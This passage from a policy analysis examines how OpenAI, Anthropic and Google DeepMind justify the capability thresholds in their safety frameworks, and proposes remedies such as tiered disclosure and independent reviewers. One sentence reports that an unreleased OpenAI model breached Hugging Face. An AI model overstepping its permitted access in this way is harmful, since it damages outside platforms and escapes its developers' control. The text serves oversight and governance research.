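Legal duties can also lead companies to publish standard wording instead of reasons. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the EU Code, with example language and blanks to fill in. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could use the template to organise a good rationale, but it would still have to work out for itself why a threshold is in the right place.

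### What companies publish

The table compares the list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their thresholds. For OpenAI, it uses the April 2025 framework.

| What an outsider needs | What the companies give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Outlines of how a model could contribute to severe harm | Enough detail to repeat the estimate |
| Evidence | Test results for particular models | Evidence for setting the threshold at this level and not another |
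| Questions and panel | General references to internal and outside specialists | The questions, and the experts' names and interests |
| Estimates and pooling rule | OpenAI's statement that it makes a "holistic judgment" | Individual estimates, and any rule for combining them |
| Dissents | Reviewers' objections, when Anthropic commissions a full external review | Disagreements among the people who set the thresholds |
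| Value judgment | OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and who approves changes at OpenAI and Anthropic | The probability of harm that each company will tolerate, and why |
| Revision | Explanations of some past changes | Findings that would move a threshold |

The companies are most open about what their models can do and least open about how they set their thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* does give a reason for having two levels. High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. This explains how the levels differ but doesn't help a reader judge whether either is set in the right place.

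Readers also have to combine several documents. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework "doesn't really say anything about" the evaluations, so anyone interested in them has to turn to the system cards. The post describes the evaluations as mixed in quality.

Anthropic does better on revisions, because it often gives reasons in its log of policy changes. In April 2026, for example, it said it was updating its safety roadmap because it had met two of its goals. But readers see these reasons only after the company has made the change. If the company states its triggers in advance, readers can tell whether a threshold moved because of new evidence or because a competitor had lowered its standards. GovAI, in its analysis of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't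 follow in practice. That is reasonable, but it makes saying which constraint caused the change more important.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows why triggers should come early. Axios reported that most of the framework OpenAI was rewriting dated from 2023, and that models were by then approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger safeguards had become more urgent because of the evidence about Astra and a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. A rule that any model reaching High would start a review of the Critical level could have prompted this work sooner.

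### Objections and partial remedies

Some reasons are dangerous to publish. If a panel reports that novices nearly always fail at one laboratory step, an attacker learns where to look for help. Tiered access reduces this danger. The public could see the scenario and the overall probability. Vetted researchers could also see the estimates for each stage, and security-cleared reviewers could see the techniques. The published version should mark each place where material was removed and give the general reason, as the two American laws require.

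Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding the rationale for a threshold. A company may need to hide how it trained a model or how well an unreleased one performs, but the rationale is mostly about attackers, defenders and how much harm is tolerable, and little of that is proprietary. If a company redacts most of its rationale as a trade secret, readers have reason to suspect that it has confused the reasons for the threshold with information about the model.

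Experts may also face harassment, or pressure from employers who dislike their answers. Listing their names separately from their estimates gives them some protection. Raman and colleagues name more than 30 workshop participants without attributing views to them, and note that participants don't necessarily endorse the recommendations. On a small panel, an expert's reasons can still identify them, especially if only one member has worked in a weapons programme. Organisers could let experts approve a summary of their reasons, and show the original only to an independent reviewer.

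Companies may be reluctant to publish their reasons for a threshold. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish as few reasons as possible. But both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong should be safe. Regulators could encourage candour by confirming this.

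Publishing the threshold also makes it easier to game. A company that knows the threshold is 11 tasks can stop improving its prompts once the model solves 10. Keeping the threshold secret would be worse, because outsiders could not hold the company to it. A better approach is to publish the threshold, keep the tasks secret, and have outside testers choose the prompts and budget and draw 20 tasks from a larger pool for each test.

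None of these remedies lets the public check what a company has withheld, so an independent reviewer has to see everything. Under the EU Code, companies must generally give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible.

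These arrangements concern the safety of models, but reviewers could examine the reasons for a threshold in the same way. They would receive the full evidence pack, the names and the individual estimates, then publish an opinion on whether the public version is accurate and whether the redactions matter. For example, a reviewer might report that the secret evidence lowered the panel's cut score from 14 to 12, without revealing the evidence. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, so the body with a mandate should choose the reviewer and pay the fee, even if it recovers the cost from the company.
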